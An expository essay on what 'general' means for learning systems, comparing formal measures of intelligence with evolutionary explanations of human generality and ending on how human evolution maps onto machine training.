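# Can training on many environments and loss functions produce general intelligence?

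## What does it mean for a learning system to be general?

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for each case. Many of these programs do one job, such as recognising handwriting or playing chess. Others do a wide range of jobs, including some that nobody trained them to do, and people call those systems general. "General" can mean that a system already does many things well, or that it can learn things it has never encountered, and a system may be good at many things without being good at learning new ones, or the reverse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with roughly human breadth, is ambiguous in the same way.

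### Training, environments and generalisation

Suppose engineers want a program to judge chess positions. Its core is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a position as a list of numbers and outputs a single number, the estimated chance that White wins. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. Suppose the network outputs 0.30 for a position from a game that White won. The right answer was 1, so the error is 0.70. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, can be the square of the error, here 0.49. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. The network might now output 0.32 for the same position, which gives a loss of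 0.46. The program repeats this with other positions, and after millions of steps the estimates are good.

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, generated its own training positions by playing against itself. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A reward is a number that training increases, unlike a loss, which it decreases. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Much of its strength therefore came from the network's trained judgement rather than the amount of searching.

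The environment is the world in which a system acts and gets feedback. For a chess program, it consists of the board, the rules, the opponent and the result. The training distribution is the range of cases from which training examples are drawn, and how often each case occurs. AlphaZero's training examples came from its own games, in which standard openings occurred often and positions with nine white queens almost never occurred.

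Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in training. Chess requires some of it because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, estimates that there are 10<sup>47</sup>. Most middlegames are therefore new to the network, but they resemble the ones it trained on, so playing them well is near generalisation. Far generalisation means doing well on cases that don't resemble those in training. For example, Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

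AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* credits it as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Its learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Claims about generality often conflate a learning method that works in many domains with a trained system that does. The generality of the trained system matters for most of what follows.

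### Two routes to doing many things

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguished two approaches to building AI that does well at many tasks in *AGI safety from first principles*. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, the system draws on what it learned from earlier tasks to take on new ones with little or no training specific to them. A company could make the same product, a program that plays fifty board games, by training it on all fifty or by training it on forty and relying on what carries over to the other ten.

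Ngo treated the two approaches as regions of a spectrum, using AlphaZero as his example. Analytics Vidhya's *Artificial General Intelligence Safety*, a summary of his text, recounts that the program learned by playing itself and then faced human opponents. If playing itself and playing people count as one task, AlphaZero did what its developers had trained it to do, but if they count as two, it generalised from one to the other. The choice depends on how the person describing the tasks divides them, not on anything inside the program.

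The distinction is still meaningful. Any sensible way of dividing up tasks would put chess against a copy of oneself close to chess against a grandmaster and far from contract law. The arbitrariness of the division matters mainly for cases between these extremes. The task-based approach also has merit. Ngo thought that, with enough data, it might produce good self-driving cars before anything like AGI could.

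In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Ngo described three ways to think about generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He suggested that memorised rules of thumb can be enough for a narrow domain but not for these abilities, which require something "able to get more out of less". He said nobody yet had a precise theory of what that something is. There are precise proposals for measuring it, but they disagree.

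### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then formalized this definition mathematically. The agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, test or job can be described as an exchange of actions, observations and rewards.

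Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
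- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.
- $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the result.

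Deep Blue does badly on this scale. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. But it fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", since the table does not record the learner's previous action. An agent that remembers two steps back succeeds there and ranks higher still. Agents are not told which environment they are in, so they must work that out from experience to get a high total.

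Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A longer search may find a shorter description without proving that it is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so any practical test can only estimate it by running the agent on a finite sample of environments.

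A deeper dispute is over how to weight the environments. Some weighting is unavoidable, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter also concede an odd result of their weights, which is that humans might not score especially high because their brains are specialised for human senses. Any claim that a system is general assumes some set of tasks, stated or not, and using "human-level" as the standard does not avoid that choice. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that human competence is itself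 an adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks.

### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that conclusion and takes the range of human tasks as his scope. He mainly objects to measuring performance, which he argues developers can raise by building in knowledge or adding data. His hypothetical example is a table that stores a good move for every position in its data and answers a new position with the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table would master any video game but be useless at everything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

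Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His full formula is long, but at its core each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope, with more weight on those that the evaluator values more. Priors are the relevant information in the system before training starts. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. If two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength, the one that needed less experience is the more intelligent.

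Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test departs from the training. It is the extra information needed to turn the shortest program that performs perfectly in training into one that passes the test, as a fraction of the passing program's length. Chollet illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the shortest training solution already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

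He also divides generalisation into finer grades than near and far. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation means handling unexpected situations across a whole category of activity, such as a household robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. For the higher grades, he wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare the system for them.

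Chollet's formula cannot be computed exactly either, because it uses the same kind of shortest-program length as Legg and Hutter's. He offered it as a guide and provided a set of visual puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, as a practical approximation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that it is inconsistent to speak of general intelligence while admitting, as Chollet does, that human cognition is "general" only in a limited sense. This objection is weak, since he says openly that generality is always relative to a scope. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more serious objection that an approach of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Efficiency at one kind of task need not predict efficiency at another.

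### Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: how far, and how evenly

Neither definition separates how much a system can do from how its successes are distributed, and a single score combines the two. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates them by taking into account the difficulty of each problem. Under this definition, a system is fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so an assistant that reliably does only simple tasks of every kind would qualify.

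Two hypothetical systems could be tested in four domains: chess, arithmetic, translation and navigation. Each domain has one problem at each of four difficulty levels, making sixteen in all.

| Difficulty | System A solves | A's share | System B solves | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 1.00 | chess, arithmetic | 0.50 |
| 2 | chess, arithmetic, translation | 0.75 | chess, arithmetic | 0.50 |
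| 3 | chess | 0.25 | chess, arithmetic | 0.50 |
| 4 | none | 0.00 | chess, arithmetic | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

Both systems solve eight problems. To compare them, plot the share solved, $\psi(h)$, against difficulty $h$, and treat each level as a band one unit wide, so that level 1 runs from 0 to 1 and so on. Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under the curve, which comes to 2 for both. The next step is to add up the successes again, this time multiplying each by its difficulty:

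$$M = \int h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

$S$ is the spread. For a given capability, it is zero, its minimum, when the system solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. System A has an $M$ of 2.25, a spread of √0.5, or about 0.71, and a generality of about 1.41. System B, which can solve the hardest chess problem in the set but fails the easiest navigation problem, has an $M$ of 4, a spread of 2 and a generality of 0.5.

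Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that a simpler check, how much a system's scores vary from task to task, can mislead. In their example, two agents both average 0.625. The first gets something right on every task and the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. Taking difficulty into account reverses this judgment, because the second agent failed only on hard problems, while the first missed every problem in one domain, including easy ones.

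Capability and generality also differ in real data. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was 0.03. In a test on letter series, two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the human participants, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed another pattern. The method's weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a support vector machine was the most general under another. The problem is worse across domains, because there is no agreed way to compare the difficulty of a translation with that of a chess problem.

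Other proposals penalise unevenness without using difficulty. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average across domains with a generalised mean, one of a family of averages in which a parameter controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The family includes the geometric mean, which in the invented example is about 0.47 for System A (domain scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25) and zero for System B (1, 1, 0 and 0).

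### Broad skill and general capability

If System A's developers had trained it at length on all four domains, its generality on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure would still be 1.41, because their experiments score a system's performance regardless of how the system acquired it. Chollet's ratio would fall, because the training would increase its denominator. The results differ because the two measures capture different properties, which need separate names.

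Broad skill is good performance on many tasks, whatever produced it. General capability is the ability to learn or solve kinds of tasks that training did not cover. Both come in degrees. Several recent schemes for grading AI mainly measure breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose five levels depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. With a wide enough training distribution, a system can reach higher levels on such a scheme by generalising only to tasks close to those it trained on. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same gap in definitions that mention learning without explaining it, since systems that "merely simulate learning through sufficiently broad pretraining" can meet them.

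Skill and general ability are easy to confuse because they usually go together in people. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. A machine may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. If two programs have identical scores in forty fields, but one trained on all forty and the other on ten, we can't distinguish them by those scores. Testing them in a forty-first field might reveal a difference, provided that the field is unlike anything either program met in training.

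## Why can humans work underwater and in space when nothing selected them for it?

Humans have taken up many fields that their ancestors never encountered. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to two of them in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the ocean. The falcon would drown in the sea and the whale would not survive an attempt to fly, but humans have flown faster than falcons and gone deeper than whales, inside "metal shells of our own design". The argument runs as follows:

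1. Human ancestors never worked in the deep sea or in space, so natural selection could not favour genes for doing so.
2. Humans learned to work in both places anyway.
3. Natural selection for other tasks therefore produced abilities that extend well beyond those tasks.

This argument is about general capability rather than broad skill, because selection did not cover the tasks involved. It is also about only one species, so it leaves open whether the same holds for machines.

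### Equipment and spleens

Human bodies are poorly suited to living underwater or in space. People can't breathe water, and a person in a vacuum without a suit loses consciousness within seconds. Bodies suffer even inside a spacecraft. *Protective alleles and precision healthcare in crewed spaceflight* lists excess carbon dioxide in the blood among the ailments of astronauts on the International Space Station.

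People learned to build equipment that surrounds the body with conditions it already tolerates. In 1960 Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh reached the deepest known part of the ocean, nearly 11 kilometres down, in a steel sphere full of air. This required metallurgy, chemistry, pressure calculations and the cooperation of many people, all of which were as new to the species as the deep sea. Yudkowsky and Soares note that our ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so we need to explain how brains that evolved under those conditions can do much harder engineering.

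Selection can also adapt the human body to diving, if people dive over enough generations. The Bajau of Southeast Asia have lived from the sea for over 1,000 years, and they dive to more than 70 metres with only weights and wooden goggles. During a dive, the spleen contracts and releases about 160 millilitres of red blood cells, which raises the blood's oxygen content by 2.8 to 9.6 per cent. *Physiological and Genetic Adaptations to Diving in Sea Nomads* (Ilardo, Moltke and colleagues, 2018) used ultrasound to measure the spleens of 59 Bajau and 34 Saluan, a neighbouring people who have little to do with the sea. After excluding close relatives, the study compared 43 Bajau with 33 Saluan.

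The Bajau spleens were 50 per cent larger, in divers and non-divers alike, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Diving genes keep sea nomads in the oxygen free swim*. This similarity suggests inheritance rather than practice, as do the genetic data. Just under half of the Bajau carry a gene variant associated with a larger spleen, compared with 6 per cent of the Saluan and 3 per cent of Han Chinese, according to Scientific American's *“Sea Nomads” May Have Evolved to Be the World’s Elite Divers*. Practice may still contribute. *Apnoea as a novel method to improve exercise performance* describes experiments in which eight weeks of breath-hold training enlarged people's spleens, although a six-week experiment found no such effect.

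The Bajau are a limited exception to the claim that nothing selected humans for diving. Many generations of selection helped them dive to about 70 metres, but they still used goggles and weights. Equipment has taken people about 150 times as deep without any known genetic change.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, noticed a similar gap between what humans can do and what their ancestors needed. He raised the problem in 1869 and developed it the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He argued that natural selection favours only what is useful at the time, so it can't give a species an organ far better than its way of life requires. He then compared skull sizes and, on a scale where an ape's brain is 10, put the brains of the people he called savages at 26 and those of "civilized man" at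 32. Yet he believed that hunting and gathering took hardly more intelligence than wolves or monkeys have, so he thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough. The human brain looked to him like an organ "prepared in advance" for civilisation, and he inferred that some power other than natural selection had prepared it.

Wallace's low opinion of foragers reflected the racial prejudice of his time. Foraging is difficult, which makes his puzzle much smaller. Within months, the American philosopher Chauncey Wright answered his other assumption, that selection cannot produce surplus ability. In *Limits of Natural Selection*, Wright proposed that whatever a brain can do beyond its owner's needs may be a side effect of useful powers. He pointed out that many animals use suction, and mechanical pumps work on the same principle, but nobody concludes that nature gave animals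 suction in anticipation of pumps. He suggested that the useful power was language. Even a slight command of it might take more brainpower than the greatest proficiency at anything else, and a brain capable of language might need little more to be capable of philosophy.

Wright's answer makes a guiding mind unnecessary, but it doesn't establish which useful powers had such wide side effects, or why other animals with useful powers didn't gain surplus abilities on the same scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised the question again in 2010, in a passage quoted by Why Evolution Is True's *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010). He asked why people can do science, mathematics, philosophy and law, when foragers had no opportunity to use such talents and would have gained no reproductive advantage from them.

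### A general mechanism for new problems

The simplest explanation is that humans evolved a mechanism for solving new problems of any kind, but many evolutionary psychologists doubt this. They describe the mind as mostly a collection of modules that each handle one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or judging distances, quickly and without conscious effort. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of this school, argue that only conditions that recur over many generations can shape a complex adaptation. They also argue that "jacks of all trades are masters of none", so general-purpose mechanisms are weak.

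In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) accept that the mind has modules for stable, recurring problems but think these are only part of it. A module links a characteristic input to a characteristic output. A new problem has no characteristic output, so no module for it can exist, yet people routinely solve new problems.

Chiappe and MacDonald acknowledge that a purely general problem-solver could do infinitely many things at any moment, and would have no way to tell which problems matter or when it had solved one. They argue that evolution specified the goals and left the means open. A hungry child can cry for its parent, copy someone who has found food, stumble on a solution by accident or work out a plan. The child looks for food because it is hungry, and learns that a method worked when the hunger goes away. Selection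 can therefore favor any mechanism that gets food, including one that invents methods no ancestor used.

Some of the evidence comes from animals. Ravens can get meat hanging from a perch on a long string by pulling up a length with the beak, holding it with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence is not, and some ravens never work it out. In rats, scores on five problem-solving tests tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 34 per cent of the variation, similar to the figure in people. This common factor, known as *g*, is closely related in humans to working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. One study found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes, which help manage goals and attention, scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of reasoning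 about unfamiliar patterns than people with similar acquired knowledge.

These findings make it likely that brains contain some machinery that serves many tasks, but they are weaker evidence about why humans can build submarines and chimpanzees can't. The human correlations describe differences between people, and the causes of those differences may have little to do with the differences between species. Height, for example, helps predict who will succeed at basketball, but it does not explain why humans can play it and other animals can't. Rats also have a common factor but build nothing comparable to human technology, so having a common factor may not be enough to explain what humans can do.

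### Old abilities in new subjects

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. In their account, as Chiappe and MacDonald describe it, the mind can mark information as true only under certain conditions and reason with it under those conditions. For example, a diver can accept that there is air to breathe inside a diving bell without concluding that there is air elsewhere underwater. This lets people explore the consequences of unusual local conditions and improvise a plan for them, while protecting their general beliefs.

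Pinker's explanation has two parts. The first, from *The cognitive niche* (2010), is that intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals have defences such as poison, shells, speed and stealth, which change only as fast as the species evolves. People can overcome these defences within a lifetime by reasoning about them and making weapons and traps. On this account, foragers need much more thought than Wallace estimated.

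The second part explains how the same intelligence can handle law and mathematics. *The cognitive niche* proposes that people can use metaphorical abstraction to apply faculties that evolved for physical problems and social coordination to abstract subjects, and to combine those faculties in new ways. Everyday language has many traces of this, as when we say that prices rise, arguments have force and deadlines approach. Pinker suggests that researchers could in principle test his account by looking for statistical signs of selection in the human genome.

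The dispute over whether the mind relies on modules or general mechanisms is partly about words. Chiappe and MacDonald rightly object that a "module" able to judge inferences about any subject is really a general mechanism. But if people understand new subjects by reusing what they know about space, objects, forces and social dealings, they should do well at subjects that map easily onto these and poorly at others. The performance of a mechanism with no such starting points would vary less between subjects.

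Selection may also have acted on structure that tasks have in common. Early humans did not work in the deep sea, but they regularly dealt with cause and effect. A footprint meant that an animal had passed, a poisoned arrow killed some time after it struck, and a snare worked only if its parts acted in the right order. Reasoning about cause and effect would have helped in every hunt, even though the details differed. Tooby and Cosmides's requirement that conditions recur is therefore compatible with broad abilities, if the recurring conditions are abstract enough. Pinker (2013), in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, puts cause-and-effect reasoning at the centre of the human way of life and treats language as a means of sharing its results.

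Nothing selected humans for diving to the ocean floor, but selection may have favoured the kind of reasoning needed to build a diving vessel. The more of that reasoning early hunters already used, the less humans had to generalise to build one. How much different fields have in common, despite their apparent differences, is a large question in its own right.

### Knowledge that accumulates

All of these explanations are based on the mental abilities of individuals, but no individual could build a spacecraft alone, even with a lifetime to do it. Some anthropologists therefore think that a special mental ability is the wrong thing to look for.

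Their standard example is Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. The anthropologist Robert Boyd writes in *Culture* that the Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. The sailors had brains no worse than those of the Inuit, but they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to hunt, dress and shelter there. That knowledge had built up over generations, and the sailors did not work it out for themselves in time. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, describes other lost explorers who could not find water, light fires or make tools in places where foragers routinely did all three.

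*The cultural niche* generalises from such cases that people may be cleverer than other animals, but no one is nearly clever enough to learn alone what they need to survive in even one habitat. Humans spread across the globe because they learn from each other and keep what works. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, observe that essentially the same genes produce arctic foragers, tropical gardeners and desert dwellers. On this view, humans got from the savannah to orbit through a very long series of small steps rather than one mind's leap, and most of the people who took a step built on what others had already done.

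The argument is strong against the idea of a lone, all-purpose genius, but less convincing as a complete explanation. Somebody had to make each improvement, and others had to understand it well enough to copy it. Chimpanzees also pass on habits, but they don't accumulate improvements to a comparable degree. Human learners must therefore differ in some way, whether in how well they reason, imitate or communicate.

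Culture may also have improved individual reasoning over evolutionary time, because animals with more opportunities to learn from others gain more from being good learners. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on zoo animals. Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species kept in similar conditions. Two species are a small sample, and they may differ for other reasons. But if the explanation holds, general problem-solving ability and dependence on culture could have evolved together, and it would be a mistake to treat them as rival explanations.

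### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans have more of some general ability than other apes, even young children should do better than other apes at every kind of task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from other people, children should at first be ahead only on social tasks, and gain their other advantages later through culture. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school.

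Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included following a reward as an experimenter moved it between hidden places, choosing the larger of two quantities, and reaching food with a stick. In the social tasks, participants copied a solution they had just watched, used gestures to find a reward, or judged what a person was trying to do. The scores are proportions of correct responses.

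| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **0.68** | **0.68** | **0.59** |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **Social tasks** | **0.74** | **0.36** | **0.33** |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind (goals and gaze) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

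Children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the hypothesis that humans have a uniform advantage in general intelligence. They favoured the explanation that children have a head start in social skills, which lets them learn everything else that people in their culture know.

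The averages hide differences between tasks. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from social learning, which the researchers measured with a single task of three trials. The two groups tied on causality, but each did better on different tasks. Children were better at working out where a reward was from a noise (0.85 against 0.61) or from the shape of a covering (0.83 against 0.68), while chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to get a reward (0.74 against 0.23). Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans may instead be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. This would fit selection for reasoning about causes at least as well as selection for purely social skills.

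Two findings also weakly support a general mechanism. The children were better than either ape species at holding back an impulsive response, which is one of the functions that Chiappe and MacDonald associate with general intelligence. In all three species, individuals who were better at this did better on the physical tasks.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they scored much like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar match for ravens on an adapted version. Either these animals are equals in the abilities that matter, or the tasks are too easy to separate them, in which case a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees means less than it seems to. The toddler comparison is good evidence that humans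 do not begin life with an equal advantage in everything. But the children were two years old and the chimpanzees were ten on average, so it can't exclude a general ability that matures later, by the age at which people build submarines.

Social skills alone are not sufficient either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this sort and worse on physical ones. Dogs have not accumulated any technology.

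### Did unstable habitats select for adaptability?

Large brains use a great deal of energy, so the new abilities, whatever they were, must have brought a benefit that outweighed it. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed in the 1990s that these abilities evolved because habitats changed so often and so unpredictably that selection favoured the capacity to adjust over adaptation to any one habitat. This hypothesis is known as variability selection.

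Alternating wet and dry periods could favour flexible animals over specialists. Suppose a population of specialists grows by half in each wet period and shrinks by half in each dry one, while a population of flexible animals stays the same size in both. Each full cycle multiplies the number of specialists by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so after ten cycles only about 6 per cent of their original number remain. In a permanently wet habitat, the specialists would have outgrown the flexible animals. If each period lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, the specialists could evolve to suit the new conditions, and flexibility would lose its advantage.

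This hypothesis would answer the objection that selection can only act on what recurs, because change itself recurred. Chiappe and MacDonald adopt it for that reason and collect evidence for it. Pollen from European sites shows repeated shifts between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, with some swings between glacial and warm conditions taking only decades. The largest increases in human brain size, relative to body size, coincided with the largest swings in climate. Mammal species with larger brains tend to have more flexible behaviour and wider geographic ranges. Bird groups with relatively large forebrains invent more new ways of getting food. Some crows, for example, crack nuts by putting them under cars.

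Much of this evidence is just that brains and climatic swings grew over the same long period, when many other things also changed. Pollen from Europe is also an indirect guide to conditions in Africa, where much of human evolution took place. Richerson and Boyd, in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, complain that the hypothesis is not well specified, since it does not explain how the fluctuations would have produced human anatomy and thought in particular. Many mammals lived through the same changes, and only one lineage went on to build spacecraft. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) raises a related doubt about habitat explanations in general, because the extreme difference in intelligence between humans and other apes was not matched by an extreme difference in their habitats.

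Uncertainty can also come from social life. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) treats cognition as a way to resolve uncertainty and notes that living in groups creates some kinds of uncertainty while reducing others. Unstable habitats probably helped make flexibility worthwhile, but the evidence does not establish that they were the main cause, and the hypothesis alone does not predict how widely the resulting abilities would apply.

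### Are humans general at all?

Some critics reject the question because they think there is little generality to explain. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that humans are "very far from being general intelligences". People solve many problems when these come in a form that suits human learning, but they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a computer program chosen at random. He thought they would score very low on a scale like Legg and Hutter's. He also dismissed *g* as evidence of generality, because it reflects correlations between human abilities rather than competence in all domains.

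*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers beat him easily. Other animals navigate by echoes, which people can't do at a high level. According to the paper, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The paper also reports an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

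The diving argument requires only that human abilities extend well beyond the tasks they were selected for. The critics are right that these abilities are neither universal nor even, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that people can't match the best chess programs and that generality comes in degrees. Hassabis and Musk's defence doesn't help much against the critics, since a very simple computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason.

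The 2026 paper is less convincing on that narrower point. It says that humans adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". People have learned orbital mechanics and organic chemistry, so the claim is false if the range excludes those subjects. If the range includes them, it is wide enough to cover most of what the paper's opponents mean by "general".

Comparing humans with chimpanzees also avoids having to choose an absolute standard. Carlsen loses to computers, but no chimpanzee plays chess at all. Chimpanzees also don't do algebra, metalworking, contract law or navigation by the stars, and evolution cannot have prepared humans separately for each of these. Similarly, one commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialist.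 Such a wide advantage suggests a small number of common causes but doesn't identify them, since either a shared culture or a shared mental mechanism could spread an advantage across many fields.

Armstrong accepted that humans had been extremely successful, and took this as a sign that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". He added that human society needed a long time to reach its present power by building on its past. Anatomically modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone reached the ocean floor, in 1960, or left the atmosphere, in 1961.

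## Does human evolution tell us what machine training will produce?

People often use human evolution to predict AI. They usually argue that if selection for other tasks gave humans broad abilities, training a network on enough tasks should do the same for a machine. Whether this follows depends on which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution, and researchers disagree about that.

### Two ways to draw the analogy

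Human abilities come from two nested loops. The outer loop is natural selection, which changed the human genome over millions of years. The inner loop is the learning each person does within a lifetime. Very little of what a person learns passes back to the genome. If a woman learns to navigate by the stars, her children inherit her genes but must learn navigation for themselves.

Machine training can be compared to either evolution or a human lifetime. In the first comparison, training adjusts weights as selection adjusted genes. Through in-context learning, the finished network then learns from its input, faster than it did in training and without further changes to its weights. In the second comparison, the network starts with no knowledge and learns from data as a child learns from experience. Evolution then corresponds to the work of the engineers, who write the training code and keep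 the versions that do well.

| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers' work on the training code |
| The genome | The trained weights | The training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training |
| A person's knowledge and habits | What the system has picked up from its current input | The trained weights |
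| Learning to work underwater | A trained system masters an unfamiliar task with its weights fixed | Engineers train a fresh network, with the same code, on the new task |

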